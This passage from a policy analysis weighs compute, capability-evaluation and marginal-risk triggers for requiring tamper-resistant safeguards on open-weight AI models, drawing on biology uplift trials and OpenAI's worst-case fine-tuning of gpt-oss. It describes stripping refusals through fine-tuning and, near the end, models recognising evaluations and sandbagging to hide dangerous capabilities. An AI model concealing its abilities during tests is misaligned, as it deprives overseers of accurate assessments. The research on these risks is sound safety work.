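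More compute does not reliably mean better performance across different kinds of model. EVEscape beat the fine-tuned Evo 2 with far less compute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that also works on biosecurity, reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. A compute threshold would therefore cover the large, versatile models and miss the small tools that do best at a particular dangerous task.

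Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit biology. They note that researchers have not established scaling laws for specialised biological tools, and that data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models. The tools also need about 100 times less compute, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many developers. Heim and Koessler are more open to a threshold for larger models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, though there is little evidence on scaling for these models either.

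#### How many harmless models it would catch

At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $330,000, and one of 10^22 costs about $33,000. A threshold of 10^23 would cover few models, since most in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. But it would miss ESM-2, the model biologists most often build on. A threshold of 10^22 would cover the 3B version of ESM-2, but also many university projects on crops, enzymes and drugs.

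As a rough calculation, if 13 of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database were dangerous, the chance *p* that any one model was dangerous would be about 1%. Covering all of them would then break even if the harm averted by covering a dangerous model were about 100 times the cost of compliance per model. The figure of 13 comes from a separate index that rated only 57 tools, so it could be far too low. On the other hand, compliance is a heavier burden for a university group than for a large company.

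#### Who decides what counts as hazardous data

The executive order's use of "primarily" does not specify whether to measure the share of biological data by tokens, examples or compute. "Hazardous" would be harder to define. Maiwald and colleagues made nested lists of viral proteins to remove. The list for human-infecting viruses covered 0.11% of the entries in their database, while the list for all viruses and their close relatives covered 4.8%. A legal definition could reasonably adopt either list, and specialists would have to revise it as biologists learned more about each virus.

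Defining the trigger by hazardous data would also exempt models whose developers filtered that data out, even though a durability requirement is meant to test whether the filtering survives tampering. Evo 2, for example, had no human viruses in its training data. To include such models, the trigger would have to cover biological sequence data in general, which would bring back the crop and enzyme models. A regulator could exempt some kinds of tool by name. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sets aside many analytical and defensive tools. But someone who tampers with a model may not use it for its intended purpose.

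#### How to class a general model fine-tuned for one field

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the open-weight language model DeepSeek-V3 on 100 billion tokens of biological sequences. Executive Order 14110 would not have covered the resulting model. The sequences amount to less than 1% of the text used in pretraining, so the model was not trained "primarily" on biological data, and its total compute is far below the order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In Europe, the developer would not normally become responsible for the new model, because the fine-tuning would use much less than a third of the original compute.

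A regulator could instead count only the FLOP spent on biological data, at any stage of training. In this example that is about 2.2 × 10^22, still below 10^23. The count would also leave out whatever the model had learned about biology from ordinary text.

A compute threshold could also cover harmless models fine-tuned from specialised ones. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database started from an existing model, and 58 of those started from some version of ESM-2. If a biological rule followed the Commission's practice of counting the compute behind any weights a developer builds on, a threshold low enough to cover the larger versions of ESM-2 would also cover every model built on them, including ones that only classify harmless proteins.

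### Whether designs matter without laboratory skill

To cause harm with a designed sequence, someone has to obtain the DNA, produce the organism and test whether it behaves as predicted, and most computational predictions fail at one of these steps. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard University, attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing. On this view, a design tool adds little for someone without a laboratory and the training to use it, and governments would do better to screen orders placed with DNA manufacturers. Righetti and colleagues also want mandatory screening of such orders. They think the misuse risk of Evo 2 is most likely low even after fine-tuning, because other public models already perform better.

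The argument is strong for novices but much weaker for trained biologists. They already have the laboratory skills, so a better design tool could remove their main remaining obstacle. Trials of how much AI helps novices in the laboratory are weak evidence about these experts. The skill barrier may also be falling. Righetti and colleagues found that a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, made it much easier for someone without a background in biology to undo Evo 2's filtering. Black and colleagues add that an attacker can tolerate more failures than a drug developer, so a model that is usually wrong may still be useful for causing harm.

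For now, the ease of removing the safeguards is a bigger obstacle to the rule than uncertainty about the tools' risk. If $80 of computing can undo the filtering, as it did for the largest model Maiwald and colleagues trained, the developer of a capable biological model has no known way to pass a serious durability test. A trigger that covered the model would in practice prevent the developer from publishing its weights.

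Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the hazardous data instead. Their models became good at predicting a family of viruses only after training on data from that family, so withholding the data could work where filtering fails. Righetti and colleagues favour a tiered system that would require researchers to prove their identity and get approval before using the most dangerous new datasets. This system would do little about existing data, since most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

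## How would a capability-evaluation trigger work for open weights?

Training compute is a poor indicator of how dangerous a small biological model is, and a compute threshold misses distilled models that inherit a stronger model's abilities. A capability evaluation instead tests for the dangerous ability directly, by measuring whether a model can do a specified task or help a person do it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the safety policies of large AI developers as nested if-then commitments. If a model's tested ability crosses a threshold in a field such as biology or hacking, the developer applies safeguards chosen in advance. A trigger for tamper-resistance requirements could take the same form. If a model could do serious harm after someone tampered with it, its developer would have to demonstrate tamper resistance before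 publishing the weights.

### From a harm to a decision

A capability evaluation starts with a harm specific enough to test for. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names catastrophic outcomes in three areas (chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control) and gives threat scenarios for each, separating skilled attackers from unskilled ones. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. That definition specifies an attacker, an outcome and a comparison with what the attacker could do without the model. A model might help a novice a great deal and a trained virologist hardly at all, so the choice of attacker can determine the result. Zhang complains that developers often leave the attacker vague, and proposes describing one by six attributes: technical sophistication,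 knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Evaluators then pick what Tse and colleagues call bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether an attacker succeeds. In biology, OpenAI looks at tacit knowledge (practical know-how that textbooks leave out) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. In cybersecurity, it looks at whether a model can chain many steps to break into a network.

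The test tasks are mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) introduced one such set, TroubleshootingBench. Biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online, then introduced errors and asked what had gone wrong. The set has 52 procedures with three questions each. Twelve other experts answered one question per procedure, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores as its indicator. A model's score would be hard to interpret without such a human baseline.

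Elicitation means trying to get the model to show its full ability in capability tests, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Evaluators compare the result with the threshold. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign a risk level, usually based on tests of a version without safety mitigations. That level determines which safeguards the company must put in place before deployment.

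### Testing for what an attacker could extract

An evaluator can give a closed model credit for refusals, filters and monitoring, but almost none of that credit carries over to open weights. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by the capabilities a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning. They distinguish four kinds of outsider: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Publishing the weights gives all four access at once. A professional team can also remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download, so an evaluator worried about novices still has to test against experts.

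This is why their framework sets lower misuse thresholds for open weights than for closed models, though it does not specify how much lower.

Testing only the released version of a model can badly understate its capabilities. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. With its refusals removed and some extra training, it beat the human expert baseline. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between a model with safeguards and the same model without them the safety gap. It used several techniques to remove the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap in biochemical and cyber capabilities widened with model size. A trigger that relied on the released version would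 therefore underestimate the largest models most. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers use a model's planned size to estimate the gap before training it.

It is harder to decide how strongly the evaluator should attack the model. If the trigger already includes worst-case fine-tuning at full strength, it becomes the durability test, and every developer would have to run the full test. A model that stays harmless under the attack passes both, and if a model becomes dangerous, its safeguards have failed.

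A more useful arrangement would start with a lighter treatment, such as removing refusals and adding good tools, and reserve the full attack for models that score above a cautious threshold. The gpt-oss results give this some support, since Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology gains to removing refusals and using a web browser, both of which a light test could include.

However, the lighter test would be unfair because a developer might pass only because it had filtered its pretraining data, and nobody would have checked whether fine-tuning could undo the filter's effect. Any developer that relies on filtering to stay below the threshold should have to take the full test.

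### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published test of this kind is Wallace and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, data from the dangerous field and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That budget is generous, since $4 million at $1.80 per processor-hour would buy more than the 2.1 million processor-hours OpenAI spent training gpt-oss-120b.

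The researchers first added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general ability, as measured by graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same.

#### Biology

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further on biology with a web browser, because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing raised scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public biology and chemistry questions, OpenAI's own set on tacit knowledge, and the web-research tasks it had used for its Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had OpenAI's closed model o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

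They compared the result with a version of o3 that does not refuse and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in procedures) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
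| Gryphon Free Response (stages of creating a threat) | about 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Significantly better |

The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline on the Gryphon questions but still fell below it on debugging procedures, despite the extra data. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also ran four tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not improve the results.

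OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction. After both had the same anti-refusal training, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data evidently did little. This fits with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filters that worked removed hazardous documents altogether.

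#### Cybersecurity

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. They gave the model a web browser and a terminal with standard security-testing software, and blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

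The training barely helped. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored better than o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

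Other methods, including imitation of successful attempts by a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts raised the chance of success, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not.

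These cyber results date from mid-2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. The finding that fine-tuning adds little to a model with weak hacking skills may not hold for the open-weight models that eventually match Mythos.

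#### The release decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the company's decision to publish the weights. The first was whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach that level, even with the company's own training methods. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of its tests.

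The study probably gives a fair idea of what most attackers could have achieved at the time, since few have training methods as good as OpenAI's. But it gives only a lower bound on the model's maximum capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, left out important skills and contained no real examples of unknown software flaws, and that better tool setups might have raised the scores. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

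The gpt-oss study's most important omission for a durability requirement is that it did not test adding back the documents OpenAI had filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues used this attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and it is the obvious way to test a filter. The study supports the conclusion that gpt-oss was not dangerous enough to need durable safeguards in 2025, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards were durable.

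### Thresholds in use and proposed

Other developers have since adopted parts of this approach. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026 after a milder version of the test. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests and testing them on weapons and hacking. The company did not report training them to be better at either. The fine-tuned models remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and four outside organisations that tested Inkling before release found no capability that meaningfully raised the risk. The company accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open weights, so its case for release rests on the models' limited abilities. It calls its approach a high-level framework and has yet to publish stop conditions.

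Thinking Machines also favours releasing a model in stages, beginning with monitored access for a limited group. It places hosted fine-tuning between that stage and open weights. Customers retrain a model that stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can still watch for misuse and cut off access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

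Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- Green covers models whose remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. The developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow covers models whose risk is tolerable only with mitigations. The developer should choose a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers.
- Red covers models that cross a red line in a field such as biological threats or cyber offence. The developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

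Tse and colleagues assign a model to a zone by considering together the setting in which people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the harm. This is sensible but imprecise, so two competent assessors could easily put the same model in different zones.

The framework's main example is GLM-5.3, whose developer, Z.AI, helped write the framework. Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI first gave the model to vetted security partners for evaluation in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through an online interface. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but the earlier restrictions no longer protected anyone once the weights were public. A staged release therefore delays the need for durable safeguards but does not remove it.

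Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, 2026). Meta's framework sets thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a threat scenario. If a model would contribute substantially, Meta commits to defining, implementing and validating safeguards before deployment. That would amount to a durability requirement for open releases if validation included trying to fine-tune the safeguards away. Meta also promises to publish a report on each frontier release, open or closed, and to update it when a closed model becomes open. This is an improvement on 2025, when *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported that Meta had published its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework.

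Özcan and colleagues at a Brussels think tank come closest in principle to a durability requirement. They would allow developers to open a model only with credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. Tse and colleagues make durability a factor in the estimate of remaining risk, and advise developers to report that estimate with wider uncertainty than they would for a closed model. They also support designing evaluations specifically for open-weight releases, citing a June 2026 paper by Paskov and colleagues, *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. None of the schemes described here specifies how much tampering a safeguard must withstand before a developer may publish the weights.

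### Marginal risk as a rival yardstick

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on comparisons with models that anyone could already download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that assessors should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

The marginal-risk reasoning is sound for a single release, since durable safeguards avert little harm when an equally capable model without them is already available. It also protects developers from being blamed for dangers that others created. But the comparison needs an agreed baseline, which is hard to establish. OpenAI used o3 to represent what an attacker could get by tricking a closed model into helping. However, a closed model's developer can still ban the attacker or fix the weakness, so a closed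 and an open-weight model are not equivalent even when their scores match.

A bigger problem is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a rule lets a developer publish any model that scores at most four points above the best existing open-weight model on a test of biological skill. Fine-tuned gpt-oss had about that lead over DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests. If each new model scores four points above the last, then after five releases the best open-weight model scores 20 points higher, although every release complied with the rule. The developer with the lowest standards can also raise the baseline for everyone else by publishing a much stronger model. Wallace and colleagues warn about this drift and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

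Marginal risk also differs from one attacker to another. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what each group gains from a release:

gain = *q* × e^(−*λt*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the group would find a substitute if the developer withheld the model, and *t* is how many years ahead the policymaker looks. Commey's example values for *λ* are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the release adds about 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Small-time attackers with almost no other route to such a model gain nearly all of its usefulness.

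Commey chose these rates for illustration. The formula shows why a single figure for marginal risk can mislead, since a release may add little for a state agency and a great deal for an amateur. Commey assumes that default safeguards can still deter amateurs because only sophisticated attackers would remove them. That seems too optimistic, given how widely people already download models with their refusals removed. A safeguard that skilled attackers cannot remove also protects against the many people who would otherwise download the modified model.

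A regulator could measure marginal risk against a fixed, dated list of models. A developer could still argue that its model adds no risk beyond the models on that list, but later releases would not weaken the rule. The case for a fixed baseline weakens once dangerous open-weight models circulate widely.

### A cheaper general score

Retraining every candidate model for several dangerous fields would be expensive, and Casper and colleagues point out that the cost of fine-tuning makes tampering tests especially hard to run across thousands of models. Measuring general ability with ordinary benchmarks is cheaper. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a general-ability score for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to identify models with "high-impact capabilities" under the AI Act.

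One proposal uses six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test whether a model can carry out longer software and machine-learning work, and developers would run only a subset of each.

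Combining the results takes weights, which Hobbhahn and colleagues derive by principal component analysis. This statistical method finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. They first put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's mean *m* and dividing by its spread *s*. A model's overall score is then

score = Σ *c* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *x* is the model's result on a benchmark, *c* is the weight that the analysis assigns to that benchmark, and the sum runs over all the benchmarks. Since *m*, *s* and *c* stay fixed until the next update, the formula reduces to a weighted sum. From the results of 33 models on the first four benchmarks, they obtained

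score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 − 5.25.

The threshold is the score of a reference model, which the regulator picks. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for their example. With its four results, the equation gives

3.27 × 0.439 + 2.60 × 0.735 + 1.98 × 0.902 + 2.30 × 0.476 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98.

The table gives 0.993 because the calculation used unrounded weights. Any model that scores at least 0.993 would count as having high-impact capabilities.

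| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 | Reference |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 | No |

The score and the compute threshold give opposite results for two open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B is over the European compute threshold but scores below GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V3 is under the threshold but scores well above GPT-4o. Here the benchmarks reflect capability more accurately than compute does, since DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama on all four.

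DeepSeek-R1's result shows how the method can go wrong. R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3 and should have scored higher, but it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that R1's elicitation was broken and that the whole table is only a proof of concept.

To save effort, they suggest that a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no more tests. The rest would be tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with example cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only models that pass this stage would be tested on the benchmarks that take more effort to run. In their table, 19 of the 33 models would need no tests after MMLU-Pro. One of them is DeepSeek-R1, so a faulty test at the first stage would have exempted one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025 from further testing.

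The ranking itself is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues dropped any one benchmark, Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The four weights are also nearly equal after adjusting for the different spreads, so a plain average would probably work almost as well and be much easier to explain to a court.

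#### What the score leaves out

More basically, the score is a limited trigger for durability because it measures general ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding benchmarks would not help in assessing biological skills. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* would get much the same score, and a protein model could not take the tests. The researchers also do not try to bring out a model's full ability, because their method only has to rank models against one another. For open weights, the evaluator would have to allow for what later fine-tuning and better tools could add. A low score would still be useful for ruling out models too weak to help with anything dangerous, provided that narrow biological models have their own rule.

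Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, and expect the threshold to rise as models improve. A rising threshold suits a rule aimed at frontier models. A regulator concerned with a fixed hazard would keep the same reference model and replace only outdated benchmarks.

The benchmarks have quickly become less useful. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In 2025 they thought that MMLU-Pro might be close to saturation and that HumanEval might no longer separate the leading models. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 95% on MATH-level-5. The researchers also wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. SWE-bench Verified has since shown more serious flaws. According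 to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the test cases OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

Saturation is a limited problem for a fixed threshold, because a test that no longer separates the best models can still show whether a weaker one has reached GPT-4o's level. Leaked questions are a bigger problem, because a weak model trained on the answers can reach the threshold, and its developer would then face a durability requirement for a model too weak to cause harm.

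## What makes evaluation triggers hard to administer?

Regulators can replace a leaked benchmark, but they will find it much harder to establish whether a model is dangerous before its weights are released, because even the best studies are often inconclusive.

### What a trial with people can settle

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people and compare them with others who lack it. Researchers call the difference in performance uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus and without instructors.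 The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. It was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made people anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

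The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and for a gap that large about 75 people per group would have been enough. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the trial would have needed

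(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 431

people in each group, more than five times as many as it had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that studies of dangerous uplift should aim for a 95% chance of detection, because overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm. That raises *z*₂ to 1.645.

| Success rate with AI, if 5% succeed without it | People per group for an 80% chance of detection | People per group for a 95% chance |
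|---|---|---|
| 10% | 431 | 715 |
| 15% | 137 | 227 |
| 25% | 46 | 76 |

With 76 or 77 people per group, the trial had a very good chance of detecting a fivefold rise (bottom row), so the models of mid-2025 probably did not give novices that much help in the laboratory. The trial could easily have missed a doubling.

A regulator that covered only models shown to raise success by a statistically significant amount would leave these models uncovered. It would also give developers a reason to run weak trials, since a trial of ten people would almost never find a significant difference, even if the model were dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence testing, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator sets the largest uplift it will tolerate beforehand, and the developer has to show that the true uplift is smaller. The pooled result of Hong and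 colleagues, whose interval ends at 2.62, would roughly pass with a threefold limit but fail with a twofold one.

Choosing the limit is a policy decision, and regulators have little to base it on beyond informed guesswork. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for example, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

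Even a clear pass would leave much uncertain about a model's risks. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded anything, such as a picture of a failed experiment. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, points out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which of terrorists' characteristics matter. Some organisations use their own employees, who may be more technically skilled than many attackers.

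A computer-based study of models from the same generation gave nearly the opposite result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. A trigger based on this study would cover the models, unlike one based on the laboratory trial.

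The laboratory trial is closer to the harm, since growing a virus takes more than answering questions, but the computer study is much easier to repeat for each new model. For a rule meant to avoid missing dangerous models more than to avoid false alarms, a result like that of Zhang and colleagues seems a good enough reason to require further tests, but a weak one for making a developer filter its training data.

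### Thresholds declared as a precaution

Some developers have acted before resolving this uncertainty. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections without having established that the model needed them. It said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had been able to for earlier models. Zhang and colleagues report that notable uplift in Anthropic's own trials on acquiring biological weapons contributed to the decision. They add that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

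This approach suits closed models. The extra protections are mostly filters and monitoring, which a developer can relax later if it was too cautious. Until then, the main drawback is that the model refuses some legitimate questions.

Declaring as a precaution that an open-weight model has reached the threshold means filtering its pretraining data or keeping its weights private. A developer that wants to publish therefore has a strong reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold, and under voluntary policies the developer makes that decision itself. Less than a month after its announcement about ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded that even a fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High, and released it. That conclusion may well have been right, but a regulator should not expect developers of open weights to be cautious as often as developers of closed models. The regulator could require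 that caution by applying the rule to any model whose developer cannot show that uplift stays under the limit.

A post by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial (METR, 2026) advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, since the filters on recent models probably took months to develop. This advice applies even more strongly to open-weight models, because developers must filter training data before a trial can test the trained model.

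### Tests that no longer rule anything out

Benchmarks used to be an easy way to show that a model posed little danger. If it did worse than experts on written virology questions, it was unlikely to help someone much in making a virus. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR notes that models now beat experts on most such tests, so the tests can no longer rule out danger.

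High scores do not prove that a model is dangerous either, as the laboratory trial showed. A trigger based on outscoring experts would catch nearly every strong model, including many that add little danger in practice. This might be acceptable for a notification duty, but false alarms are more serious for a durability requirement because of its cost.

Evaluators can write harder tests and keep the questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI released in October 2026 with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%, which leaves room to tell stronger models from weaker ones.

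Private questions make a rule less predictable, however, because a developer cannot try the test on its own model while planning a release. The regulator also has to trust whoever holds the questions. Meta, which publishes open-weight models, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. The purchase may not have affected DualChem, but a competitor whose model triggered the requirements would raise it in court.

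Regulators also can't tell from a harder test alone which score is dangerous. Someone still has to connect a score of 67% on a chemistry test to what a person could do with the model in a laboratory, and that requires the kind of trial that Hong and colleagues found difficult. METR proposes running such trials occasionally to check whether people are interpreting the cheaper tests correctly.

### Scores that come out too low

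An evaluation can understate what a model can do if the prompts are poor, tools are missing, or too little effort goes into testing. This under-elicitation makes a trigger more likely to miss dangerous models but doesn't cause false alarms, because a weak test cannot give a model skills it lacks. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not drawing out the models' full abilities. With open weights, the problem continues after the regulator's decision, because outsiders can spend years improving the prompts and tools for a model that the regulator assessed once. A trigger should therefore be set some way below the level of ability that the regulator fears.

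A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. This matters most for tests of behaviour, where a model might refuse a request during a test and comply with it elsewhere. For a capability trigger, the worry is that a model holds back a skill during the test.

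Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Sandbagging* that it is technically easy to make a model hide a capability during an evaluation. With suitable prompts, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless ones. A developer could train a model to do the same and so stay below the trigger. This is more dangerous for open weights than for a model on a company's servers, because anyone who downloaded the model could recover the hidden capability with some fine-tuning.

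An evaluator can use fine-tuning too. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore an ability that models had been trained to hide unless the prompt contained a password. Worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss should therefore reveal most hidden abilities, whether the developer or the model hid them. But the evaluator needs the weights, or at least a way to train the model, before release.

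### How little the public benchmarks cover

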